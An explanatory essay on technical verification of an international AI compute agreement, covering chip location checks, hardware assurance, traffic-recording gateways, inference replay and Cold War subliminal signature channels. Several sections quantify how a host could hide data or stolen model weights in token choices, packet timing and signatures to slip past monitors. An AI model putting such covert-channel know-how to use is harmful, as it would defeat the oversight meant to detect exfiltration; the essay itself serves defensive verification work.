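A trusted server could check a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the challenge comes from at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can make the chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look nearer without extracting the key. With the key, an ordinary computer beside the server can answer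 on behalf of a chip on another continent.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that customers could install to monitor their chips, including their locations. It presented the software as a service to owners that could not switch chips off. The H20 has since lost most of its importance because Chinese companies can now buy the faster H200 under licence, though they have ordered few.

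An AI agreement would still need something like location checks. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong discussion of the low-trust working draft, a reader objected that the scheme fails if the host can fill data centers the monitor doesn't know about, so both sides need at least a chip-tracking method they both trust. The draft's author agreed and called the likely solutions more political than technical. The H20 dispute suggests that the politics would be difficult, because a feature that lets a monitor count chips also lets a rival's military find them.

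### Proving that a chip is clean

Nvidia couldn't have settled the matter by inviting inspectors in, because being sure of a chip requires comparing it with its design, layer by layer. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes how analysts take the chip apart completely, photograph its circuitry with a scanning electron microscope and check the patterns against design files of known origin. This destroys the chip, so one that passes can't be used afterward. It also requires the design files, which companies guard closely. To work around this secrecy, the paper proposes training the image-analysis software on distorted synthetic pictures, which the owner can share with laboratories it doesn't trust.

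Quicker checks have little value against a skilled opponent. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) finds that ordinary testing gives negligible assurance against changes that leave a chip's normal behaviour alone. X-ray scans and layer-by-layer dissection provide strong evidence but take too long and cost too much to use on every chip. The paper proposes having a machine quickly measure each chip's power use, then dissecting only the chips with unusual readings. This could help a monitor use its laboratory time better, provided that tampering changes power use enough to detect.

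Some tampering may not be visible even under a microscope. The working draft cites researchers who altered a chip by changing only its dopants, the trace impurities that determine how each transistor conducts. They added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged.

Protecting the design before it goes to the factory hasn't worked well either. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested over 60 layouts of three open-source designs against four kinds of malicious addition a factory might make. Every existing defence left openings, and some gave no protection.

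*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a review for Oxford's AI governance group, covers chipmaking from design through manufacture. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends several layers of checks, with the most effort on the chips where an attack would do the most damage. It also recommends neutral verifiers and ways for companies to share data without revealing secrets. This approach would let people measure a chip's trustworthiness, which is better than assuming it. It probably won't give a guarantee to a government that fears the other's intelligence services, and the two sides would still need to find a neutral body they both accept.

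Even a perfect match between chip and design proves only that the factory followed the design. Any deliberate weakness in the design will also be in every faithful copy. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency put such a weakness into Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers.

### A chip that both sides design

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a way to deal with weaknesses in the design. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a small extra processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The extra processor could report what the AI chip has done in a way that others can verify. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip from running without a valid licence.

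Aarne and Petrie doubt that governments could simply adopt a commercial security chip. Companies rush products to market, compromise on security testing, and often tie the security features to the rest of their own hardware. Open-source designs are a better start, but Aarne and Petrie expect that suspicious states may insist on a new design for lasting trust. Engineers from all sides would develop it together and have to justify every choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie think joint work matters most for the casing, since protection against physical tampering is a less mature science than cryptography.

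Manufacturing the device raises the same problem of trust, and the proposed answer is to monitor the factory. Representatives of each bloc would be on site, and the equipment might be locked so that it could produce another design only with an international official's approval. Independent laboratories would test each processor and examine about one finished device in a thousand in depth, taking detailed images of the chip. Customers would receive devices at random, so that a cheat couldn't arrange to buy a compromised batch.

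Sampling at that rate would catch a batch of a thousand compromised devices about 63 percent of the time. That is a reasonable deterrent against large-scale secret training, which needs many chips. It does much less to prevent theft, because Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, and a single device has a one in a thousand chance of being sampled. Sampling would therefore help the monitor, who worries about large-scale cheating, far more than the host, who worries about its weights. The host would need other protection, such as keeping the device off any network that leaves the building.

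Time is the other obstacle. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof casing to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. That is quicker than redesigning the AI chip. It is also easier, because the extra processor can be much slower than the chip it monitors. Governments would also have to register or retire any powerful chips already in use that lack such a device.

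### Old, simple electronics

Kouzes and Fuller preferred equipment that inspectors could understand completely, to avoid the need for exotic inspection. They recommended components with no unnecessary functions, little or no operating system, and in some cases an older processor instead of a faster modern one. Every extra function is another place to conceal a switch and adds to the work of looking for it. MacArthur and colleagues expressed the same idea as a ban on black boxes, meaning any part that one side doesn't fully understand.

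*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), by Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, describes an extremely simple radiation detector for checking warheads. They built it around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered early home computers. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, all of which specialists have mapped, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Using a chip made in the 1970s also helps because nobody making it could have known that it would be used to inspect warheads.

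AI verification needs far more speed than that. A 6502 at its original speed of one million cycles a second carries out at most half a million instructions a second. A 100-gigabit server link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, so the processor would have to handle 25,000 bytes with each instruction. The working draft adds that merely turning the light in a fibre into digital data takes a sophisticated signal processor, and that securing the supply of such parts takes years even for one government's own use. According to the draft, three decades of arms-control research have failed to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than very minimal chips.

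Old electronics could still do small jobs at the edge of the system, such as comparing two verdicts and releasing a yes or no. That step takes very few instructions, and it is where a leak would do the most harm. For copying data streams, the draft proposes passive optical parts, which are simpler still and have no electronics to corrupt.

### Random selection from identical units

MacArthur and colleagues found a way around the dispute over who examines the device last. The two sides design it together, and the host builds or receives several identical copies and examines them all in private. The monitor then picks one copy at random to use and one or more to take home, where its engineers can dismantle them. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares, test the chosen one together, and use it. The host is the last to examine the chosen copy in private, but it has to do any tampering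 before it knows which copy the monitor will choose.

Suppose a monitor randomly chooses one of ten copies of a device to use and three others to dismantle. A host that rigs one copy has a 10 percent chance of having it used and a 30 percent chance of being caught. Rigging two gives the host its best chance of getting a rigged copy used without being caught, about 13 percent, but raises its chance of being caught to 53 percent. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication, and these odds show why, at least against a host that fears exposure.

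The odds of catching a rigged copy depend on the laboratory being able to recognise it. Random selection therefore works best with simple devices and offers much less protection against tampering with a chip's dopants. The host also has to protect the copies it has certified until the inspection, and the monitor has to watch its chosen copy from the moment of selection, inside the host's building. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues thought the practicalities were poorly understood, and warned that the method could become cumbersome and expensive if taken too far.

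Authenticating equipment would be easier in some ways at a data center than at a warhead store. A monitor would need thousands of identical taps, so dismantling a few dozen to inspect them would add little to the cost. Maintenance would be harder, because large data centers replace parts constantly and, as Kouzes and Fuller note, equipment may need authenticating again after any repair. For mass-market commercial software, they suggest that the monitor buy a copy anonymously and compare it with the code installed in the equipment. Buying anonymously makes it hard for anyone to rig the copy.

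### Separate devices that must agree

The remaining option is for each side to supply a device it made, so that each has to trust only its own. Both devices receive the same input, and nothing leaves unless their outputs match. If the monitor's device puts a secret in its output, or the host's device falsely reports compliance, the outputs won't match.

Aarne and Petrie would build this into the flexHEG, with one security processor from each bloc and perhaps several nested casings from different makers. They think this could raise the cost of security from around 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding, which would matter to the many states that can't make advanced chips.

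Requiring two processors to agree creates a new danger if a disagreement disables the device. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, the device locks down when the processors disagree. The maker of either processor could then shut off the other side's AI chips by deliberately causing a mismatch, if it had a way to trigger one. This would amount to the kill switch that Beijing suspected in the H20. The working draft is safer in this respect because a disagreement holds back a verdict and starts an investigation while the AI chips keep running.

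The draft acknowledges a small leak. A dishonest device can spoil a result on purpose, and the failure passes information to its maker. The draft counts one bit for each such fault and calls for an agreed limit on their number. The real figure could be higher, because the choice of which result to spoil also carries information. If the monitor receives a thousand verdicts a day and its device may spoil one of them, that choice carries about ten bits. At that rate, a device could give away a 256-bit encryption key in less than a month, though leaking a stolen model would take impractically long.

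Nobody has shown the full arrangement working between makers that distrust each other. The draft cites a prototype that ran 30 identical processors on a single chip. It demonstrated the cross-checking, but processors from one maker could all share the same backdoor.

The draft relies on guards, sensors and inspections to make up for the weaknesses of individual chips. Inspectors would randomly check that devices came from the side that claimed to have made them, but wouldn't need to examine the silicon. Guards who stop people opening machines would also have stopped the TEE.fail attack, which no current processor can resist alone. According to the draft, such a system could go into existing data centers within weeks or months for less than a tenth of the cost of the AI hardware, and ideally less than a hundredth. These figures are targets, since nobody has built such a system.

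For the monitor, this seems better than waiting for a chip that both countries trust, but it requires a permanent foreign presence in some of the most sensitive buildings in either country, even if the guards never read any code. Guards also can't help much if the host controls what reaches the devices. Two uncompromised machines from rival makers will produce the same false result if both receive traffic from a dummy rack, so the position of the taps matters as much as who made them. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore puts a tap on every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world.

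## Recording what a rival's data center does

A host gains little from secret computing if it can't get the results out of the data center. If engineers in Guizhou trained a forbidden model, they would want to move the weights elsewhere, and if they ran an influence campaign, the text would have to reach its readers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and four colleagues, therefore proposes a Secure Gateway Device, which nobody has built yet. It would record everything crossing a data center's boundary and remove whatever could carry a hidden message.

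### One packet's journey

Data, such as a question sent by a customer in Shanghai to a model in Guizhou, cross a network in packets. On most links, a packet holds up to 1,500 bytes of content, preceded by a header containing the addresses, sequence numbers and other details that network equipment needs to deliver the packet.

The packet arrives encrypted at a router on the edge of the site, and a computer behind the router decrypts it. The Secure Gateway Device sits just after this computer, on the way to the servers, so it handles decrypted traffic. Some operators also encrypt traffic inside the building. In that case the device hashes the encrypted traffic, and the host stores the keys so that the record can be read in a later check.

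Next the device cleans the header. Several header fields can take almost any value without affecting delivery, so they can carry hidden messages. Every connection has a port number, for example, and an accomplice outside could use port 5000 to mean zero and 5001 to mean one. At a thousand connections a second, this would send about 10 megabytes a day. When the data center opens a connection itself, it usually picks from about 28,000 port numbers, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits. The device overwrites such fields and sets any filler bytes to zero. It also keeps a table of the original values, about 200 bytes per connection, so that the answer still reaches Shanghai.

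The new sequence numbers have to be random rather than follow a fixed pattern, because outsiders who can predict them can hijack connections. But whoever chose the numbers could use them to send messages, so Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol. The host and the monitor each supply a random number generator, and each generator commits to a number before either reveals one. The device then combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the host's number is 0110 and the monitor's is 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The generators prepare numbers in bulk and the device uses them in strict order, so no packet has to wait.

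The time a packet is sent can carry a message even if its header is clean. The device therefore collects packets for about 10 milliseconds and sends them out on a fixed schedule. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of one).

Finally, a processor supplied by the monitor hashes the content of the packets in groups of an agreed size. It leaves out the headers, which the host would otherwise have to store. Only the hashes go to the monitor, over a dedicated fibre, and each side records when they arrive. The packets continue to a server, the model generates an answer, and the answer leaves through the same stages in reverse.

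Customers can write anything in their questions, so a host can always hide instructions in them. The design therefore concentrates on outputs.

### Glass that lets each side watch the other

A manufacturer can make an optical splitter by melting two fibres together and stretching them until light entering one comes out of both. The splitter has no power supply or electronics, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep either side from sending anything back along the fibre.

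The fibre that carries hashes to the monitor has a splitter on it, so the host receives exactly what the monitor receives. The host already has the packets, so it can compute the hashes itself and compare the two sets. Similar splitters elsewhere in the device let each side observe the processors it doesn't trust.

| Part | Who supplies it | What a corrupt one could do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
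| Random number generators | One from each side | Choose numbers that spell out a message | The other side's number scrambles the result |
| Header cleaner | Either side | Leave a message in a header | Both sides see the cleaned headers and know which random numbers belong there |
| Hash processor | The monitor | Send out secrets in place of hashes | The host recomputes every hash |
| Re-timer, which evens out the timing of the hashes | The host | Change or drop hashes | The hash processor gets a copy of what the re-timer sends, and compares |

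No processor in this setup has to be trusted by both sides. But the monitor's hash processor sits in the host's building, and the splitters wouldn't reveal it if the host made that processor hash invented traffic, so guards and cameras have to protect against that.

Hashes also pose a risk to the host, because a monitor that can't reverse a hash can still guess the content, hash the guess and check for a match. Chat services often send answers one token at a time, and a model may have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, a table of 200,000 hashes would reveal every answer in full. Cankaya and colleagues consider a monitor with a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, which could make about 5 × 10²⁰ guesses a month. If a thousand tokens could plausibly follow each one, that is almost enough to try every sequence of seven tokens. They suggest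 sending at least ten tokens at a time, or letting one hash cover 100 packets. Hashing 100 packets together seems safer, because a good language model could often narrow the next token to far fewer than a thousand candidates.

Keeping the full record is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips running at full capacity would send about 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes a year, nearly all of it overhead rather than the tokens themselves. Storing a year of this data on ordinary hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data center.

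### What could still get out

The host could still send messages through the timing and order of packets, the wording of answers and faked breakdowns.

On a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, a 10-millisecond batch holds up to 625,000 small packets. A host that varied only the number of packets could send about 19 bits per batch, or 1,900 bits a second. If every packet belonged to a different connection, their order could in theory encode 11 million bits per batch, or more than a gigabit a second. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing the number of packets per connection in each batch and putting the connections in a set order, so that the host could signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives a rough figure of 100 bits a second for a well-constrained link. That is far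 too slow for stealing a model, but nobody has tested the figure against real traffic.

A much bigger problem is that a host could hide data in the wording of answers. A model calculates how likely each next token is, then uses a random number to pick one. A host could rig the choice among plausible tokens so that an ordinary-looking answer also carries part of a secret file. The defence is to record the random numbers and replay the answer to see which tokens the model should have picked. Because honest replays sometimes differ slightly, the check has to tolerate some mismatches, and a host can still leak data within that tolerance.

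In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a check that limits how much information can be hidden in a model's output tokens. For a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the hidden information to under 0.5 percent of what the tokens could carry. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so less than about 0.1 bit per token remains.

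Cankaya and colleagues apply this figure to a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Together, the chips would produce 400 million tokens a second, carrying 40 million hidden bits, or 5 million bytes. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte (10¹² bytes) model would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. The assumed speed is a little high because it comes from chips that only write answers, while other chips have to process the questions. Cankaya's research note includes both kinds of chip and gives a speed of about 1,500 tokens a second per chip, at which the theft would take just over three days.

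Rinberg and colleagues report that their check would slow the theft of a terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. But they assume far less traffic, and the same small fraction of a much larger flow is still a lot of data. The large estimate assumes that every chip is busy and that the host can read every answer. The second assumption is realistic for a state, because the answers pass through the host's own equipment after leaving the device.

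Forty million bits a second could carry hidden text instead of stolen or secret weights, at about 2.4 million tokens a second, or roughly 0.6 percent of the data center's open output. A host could give a small share of its chips to a secret influence campaign and send all of the campaign's text out inside other people's answers.

The replay check also raises false alarms on about one honest token in 10,000, or about 190 a day in a daily sample of 3,200 answers of 600 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that honest replays differed on 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens, depending on the model. When they treated each alarm from Rinberg's check as decisive, the check flagged nearly all honest traffic and missed one kind of attack entirely. Their own method, which adds up weak evidence across many answers, raised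 no false alarms in their tests and caught that attack within about 14 answers. But an attacker who leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token sometimes went unnoticed over 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the terabyte would take about eight days.

Faked breakdowns can carry very little data by comparison. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 200,000 chips would have about 96 interruptions a day. If an answer can run to 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to cut it off can carry 13 bits, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day. The choice of which answer to interrupt would add some more. Even several times this amount is far too little to smuggle out a model, but it could tell someone outside whether a secret experiment had worked. A monitor who cares about that has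 to check how busy the chips are as well as what leaves the building.

### Making AI computation repeat exactly

The 40-megabit leak exists only because replays don't match perfectly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round at every step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the machine adds from left to right, because rounding removes each small number. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. An AI chip divides each large sum among many circuits, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it handles together). When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference sometimes changes which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

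Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether answers repeat when all these conditions stay the same. The tests ran models from several Chinese companies and France's Mistral on rented Nvidia chips, with ordinary software and no special settings. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type from different rental companies. The only true randomness came from a routine for some compressed models, in which parallel threads add their results in whatever order they finish. A different routine for the same model gave repeatable results.

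To make replay exact, the host would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number.

Replay may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In one test on a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in one layer. Replaying a sample of 3,200 answers a day from a model with 100 billion active weights would keep about three server processors busy without imitating the rounding, or at least thirty with it. That sample has a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreports one answer in a thousand.

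With exact replay, the monitor can treat any altered token as cheating, and checking a sample of answers limits the total leak. Suppose the monitor replays 3,200 answers a day from the 200,000-chip data center, and the host packs 17 bits into every token of the answers it alters. However thinly the host spreads the altered answers, the monitor has a 96 percent chance of catching it by the time 73 gigabytes have leaked, about 7 percent of the model. Real answers would carry much less hidden data because they have to read like sensible text. The parties would also have to fix the model's random numbers in advance, or the host could choose numbers that encoded its message.

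Rounding can also expose unreported work. If the host slips an extra request into a batch, the batch size changes, and often the last digits of the results do too. This works less well while the model is processing a long question. In Cankaya's tests, questions of more than about 4,000 tokens gave the same digits at every batch size, and the average question in a large survey of AI use had 5,400 tokens. DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results at any batch size, which makes replay simpler but removes this clue. The parties would therefore have to agree on which kind of software the host may use.

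Cankaya also wrote the working draft and led the gateway design, so evidence from elsewhere is valuable. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) provides some for smaller models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. Repeated runs with common software gave identical results, but changing the batch size altered them slightly.

The evidence that exact replay works is much weaker for training than for inference. A reader of the working draft objected that a single unrepeatable component breaks exact replay and that any software update might introduce one, and expected companies to respond by moving their serious work to machines outside the scheme. The reader accepted Cankaya's reply that repeatable results are normal for inference, but maintained the objection for training. Cankaya's study supports this distinction, since some standard training routines add numbers in random order. Repeatable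 alternatives exist, and developers of leading models already tend to prefer them because they make training more stable. Nobody has yet shown that an outside party can exactly replay a large training run.

### At the edge or between the servers

Traffic at the edge of a data center is light. Cankaya's research note considers a unit of 256 Nvidia chips that produces 385,000 tokens a second, with about 250 bytes of data for each token including its wrapping. That comes to 96 million bytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second. A data center with 200,000 chips has about 780 such units and sends out roughly 600 gigabits a second. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times heavier, the recording equipment would cost about $885,000 in parts, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data center. The hundredfold margin is there because nobody outside the companies knows what else crosses the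 edge.

Much more data moves between servers than across the data center's edge. In the Llama example, each pod of 128 chips exchanged 131 billion bytes a second with the other pods, more than two thousand times the edge traffic per chip. That is too much to store in full, so Cankaya expects monitors to record random samples. The taps would cost between 0.2 and 1.5 percent of the data center's price, depending on how deep into the network they go.

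Splitters work only on optical fibre, and they weaken the light on the original link. On the cheaper kind of fibre that many data centers use over short distances, the weakened signal is hard to restore. Inside a rack, most links are copper. Copying a signal from copper requires either altering the switch chip, which needs the manufacturer's help, or inserting a device that reads and resends the signal, which adds delay. Cankaya expects either method to take at least a year before production could start. Manufacturers also keep connecting more chips by copper. Google's largest pods hold over 9,000 chips, so a company could train a leading model inside one without any data crossing a tap at the pod's edge.

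For inference, the edge is therefore the natural place to start recording, because the questions and answers there show what the work was for, while traffic between servers consists mostly of intermediate numbers. Cankaya would next tap the links to storage, which show which models the servers load and when they save new ones. Training one model across several sites is harder to record, because the links between sites are very fast and run through unguarded places. The working draft suggests sampling those links at random, without letting the host know which link or when.

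### Timed questions to the memory

Taps record data in transit, but a monitor may also want to know what data a server is holding. In a memory challenge, the monitor uses a probe to request a randomly chosen piece of data that the host claims is on a certain server, and times the reply. A server reads its own working memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, according to the working draft, but needs one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server over a fast network. On a well-tuned connection the timing varies by only about 80 nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable.

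The same method could show that a server has no room for a secret model. The monitor fills all of the server's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the replies are correct and on time, nothing else is stored there. Filling the working memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and filling its built-in drives would take hours. The machines can't do useful work during that time.

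Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most experiments so far put the probe beside the memory, an approach that would require one probe per server and cost much more.

### Sealing the building

All the leak estimates assume that the taps cover every route out of the data center. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so a technician could carry data out in a pocket faster than any of the channels above could leak it, and guards have to prevent that. The working draft considers radio and the power lines the most serious routes for a hidden transmitter.

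Blocking every hidden signal is probably impossible, so the draft's goal is to keep any such signal below a few thousand bits a second. That would protect the weights, although even a thousand bits a second would leak 10 megabytes of text every day. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming, guards and unannounced hardware inspections. The parts would cost an estimated less than 1 percent of the price of the cluster, but nobody has installed such a system. The filters that armies use to keep signals off power lines are made in small numbers with a lot of hand assembly, so factories would have to learn to mass-produce simpler ones. The draft also does not settle how to install the taps securely, or how to power them when the electricity comes from the host.

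### What engineers have built

Many of the parts are in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading data, partly because regulators require a complete record. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans headers and timing at high speed. In both cases one organisation owns and trusts the equipment, so the hardest part of the problem doesn't arise. The Secure Gateway Device exists as a design and a software simulation, which handled 39 million bits per second, about 1/15,000 of the edge traffic in the 200,000-chip example. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model within months.

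Amodo is working on a pilot that joins network taps to a replay system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The replay uses *DiFR* (2025), a statistical test of whether the differences between a recorded answer and its replay are small enough to be rounding noise. Some data could still leak through the differences it allows, which exact replay would prevent. Amodo is also experimenting with packet hashing, power analysis and memory wiping. Its most complete result is for a different rule, a limit on the bandwidth of server trays. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Amodo has a working prototype of this limit, and MIRI's own experiments on AI chips showed that such limits separate training from inference.

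The other pilot puts more effort into attacking its own monitoring system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses them for everyday work. Lucid builds the monitoring system, and the institute's own team tries to defeat it by faking attestations, falsifying power readings, tampering with the hardware and routing data out through hidden channels. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and both have agreed to publish the results whatever they are. The project will run for 18 months. Its targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10 percent and detecting any unauthorised movement of the chips.

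Unlike the gateway design, Lucid's system keeps summary measurements of the traffic and never copies the content, so nobody could later replay a sample of answers from its records. It also identifies the loaded model through trusted execution environments, which a hostile host with physical access to the machine can break. The institute has agreed to host the equipment, and the designers learn little from a cooperative host about how a monitor would install such a system in Guizhou. Lucid says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

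Lucid also reports Amodo's grades for the whole field. The algorithms for replaying and classifying work have made significant progress, but the security of replay servers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits are all "not on track". Nobody had yet started testing a replay system's security by attacking it.

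## Proving that data are genuine and carry nothing hidden

The United States can use a record of what the machines in Guizhou did only if nobody could have changed it in transit. China will release the record only if it can check that nothing else is being sent with it. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced the same two demands in the early 1970s, when they were designing unmanned seismic stations to be placed on Soviet soil to check compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests.

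The sensors were fairly easy to protect. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, the design put them in a steel tube inside a drill hole filled with concrete, where the seismometers would detect any attempt to dig them out. The sensors would send about 100 million bits a day, or roughly 1,200 a second. The Soviets controlled the line from the top of the hole onward, so they could invent or alter readings, or record a quiet day and play it back during a nuclear test.

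The Soviets also had good reason to insist on reading every message. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm arms-control institute SIPRI, describes President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal to let each side's aircraft survey the other's territory. American documents show that a real fear of surprise attack lay behind the offer, but also that the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked good target data, which the flights would have supplied. A sealed American box sending unreadable messages out of Soviet territory would have been at least as suspicious.

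### Who can read and who can forge

Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, spent years on this problem. His *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* explains why ordinary encryption could not solve it. American forces at the time authenticated an order by adding a secret code from a sealed packet and encrypting the whole message. On a line protected this way, the Soviets would have seen only random-looking bits. Giving them the key would have let them forge messages as well as read them, because ordinary encryption uses the same key for both.

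Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in 1972. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short tag computed from all the readings with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data at once. The Americans would hand over the key afterwards so that the Soviets could recompute the tag and check that it hid no message. To hide a message and still pass this check, the Americans would have needed a key that turned the readings into the bits they wanted to send. Finding one was as hard as the forgery they feared from the Soviets, so both sides relied on the strength of the same cipher. If the Americans used a new key for each short block of data, the Soviets could check each block after little more than a satellite round trip.

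The tags could convince the Americans but nobody else. Anyone who holds the secret key can make a valid tag for any data, so if Washington had shown the United Nations a record of a Soviet explosion, Moscow could have replied that Washington had made it up.

Digital signatures became an option a few years later, when researchers first openly described public-key cryptography. The Soviets would have only the public key, which cannot make signatures. They could hold each message briefly, use the key to confirm that it contained only seismic readings and the agreed labels, and then pass it on. The labels included the station's number, the time and a message number, which would expose a replayed recording.

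This meant the host no longer had to wait, but the Americans would have made the secret key, so they could still have forged messages. Whether that mattered depended on how they planned to respond to a violation. When the Soviets broke a testing moratorium in 1961, the United States resumed its own atmospheric tests the next year without having to convince anyone else of the violation. To persuade the United Nations or its allies, it would need evidence that it could not have fabricated.

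One solution is for the package to generate its own key after both sides have sealed it, so that no person ever knows the key. *Nuclear Command and Control* adds that a government then could not disown a message by saying that the official in charge of the key had defected. But both sides would have to trust whoever built the package. The Sandia team considered a single key to which every party contributed and ran into the same problem of trusting the equipment.

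They settled on a chain of separate devices. The host, the monitor and at least one outside arbiter would each put a signing device in the hole, with a secret key known only to that party. The first device would sign the readings, the next would sign the result, and so on. All parties would hold all the public keys. A forger would need every secret key, so if the Soviets published theirs to claim that anyone could have signed an incriminating record, the other signatures would still authenticate it. In the worst case for the Americans, all the other parties would conspire, and the Americans would know the truth but be unable to prove it.

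A later Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, concludes that each party then has to trust only the part it contributed. This conclusion relies on the paper's assumptions that the sensors are sound and that anyone who cheats does so by manipulating the data.

### Messages hidden in valid signatures

Simmons also found a way around the host's check. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviets count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether it held a missile, in a signed message that passed through an American facility. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify a silo, because ten bits can take 1,024 values. If the sensors could hide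 that much in their messages, a surprise attack could aim at 100 silos instead of 1,000.

Simmons called the hiding place a *subliminal channel*. Suppose a message can be validly signed in two ways. A device that sends one signature to mean zero and the other to mean one passes on a bit, and the host sees only a valid signature on an ordinary message.

Some signature schemes have room for far more than one bit. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example that uses the scheme of the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. The signer publishes a prime number *p*, a base *g* and a public key *k* = *g*ᵘ mod *p*, and keeps *u* secret. ("Mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*.) To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, computes *x* = *g*ʳ mod *p*, and finds the *y* for which

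*m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair *x* and *y*. Anyone can check it by confirming that *k*ˣ × *x*ʸ and *g*ᵐ leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

For example, if *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and *u* = 7, then *k* = 17. If the message is 19 and the signer picks *r* = 3, the signature is *x* = 10 and *y* = 5, and both sides of the check equal 7. An accomplice who knows *u* can solve the equation for *r* and get 3. An honest signer would have picked that 3 at random, while a dishonest one would have used it as the secret message. The signature is the same in both cases, so inspecting it cannot reveal which happened. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

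The accomplice doesn't need the secret key. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a device can keep trying random numbers until ten agreed binary digits of the signature match the hidden message. That takes about a thousand tries, which a computer can do quickly.

ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons saw the problem after experts had approved the silo scheme. The National Security Agency accepted the attack in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, and in Simmons's account the government dropped the scheme because of its cost. A reader of the blog doubts part of the background, since the arms treaty of the time did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have been thinking of a different missile, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that.

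The simplest remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the device cannot hide information in its choice of signature. Some versions of RSA, the oldest widely used scheme, work this way.

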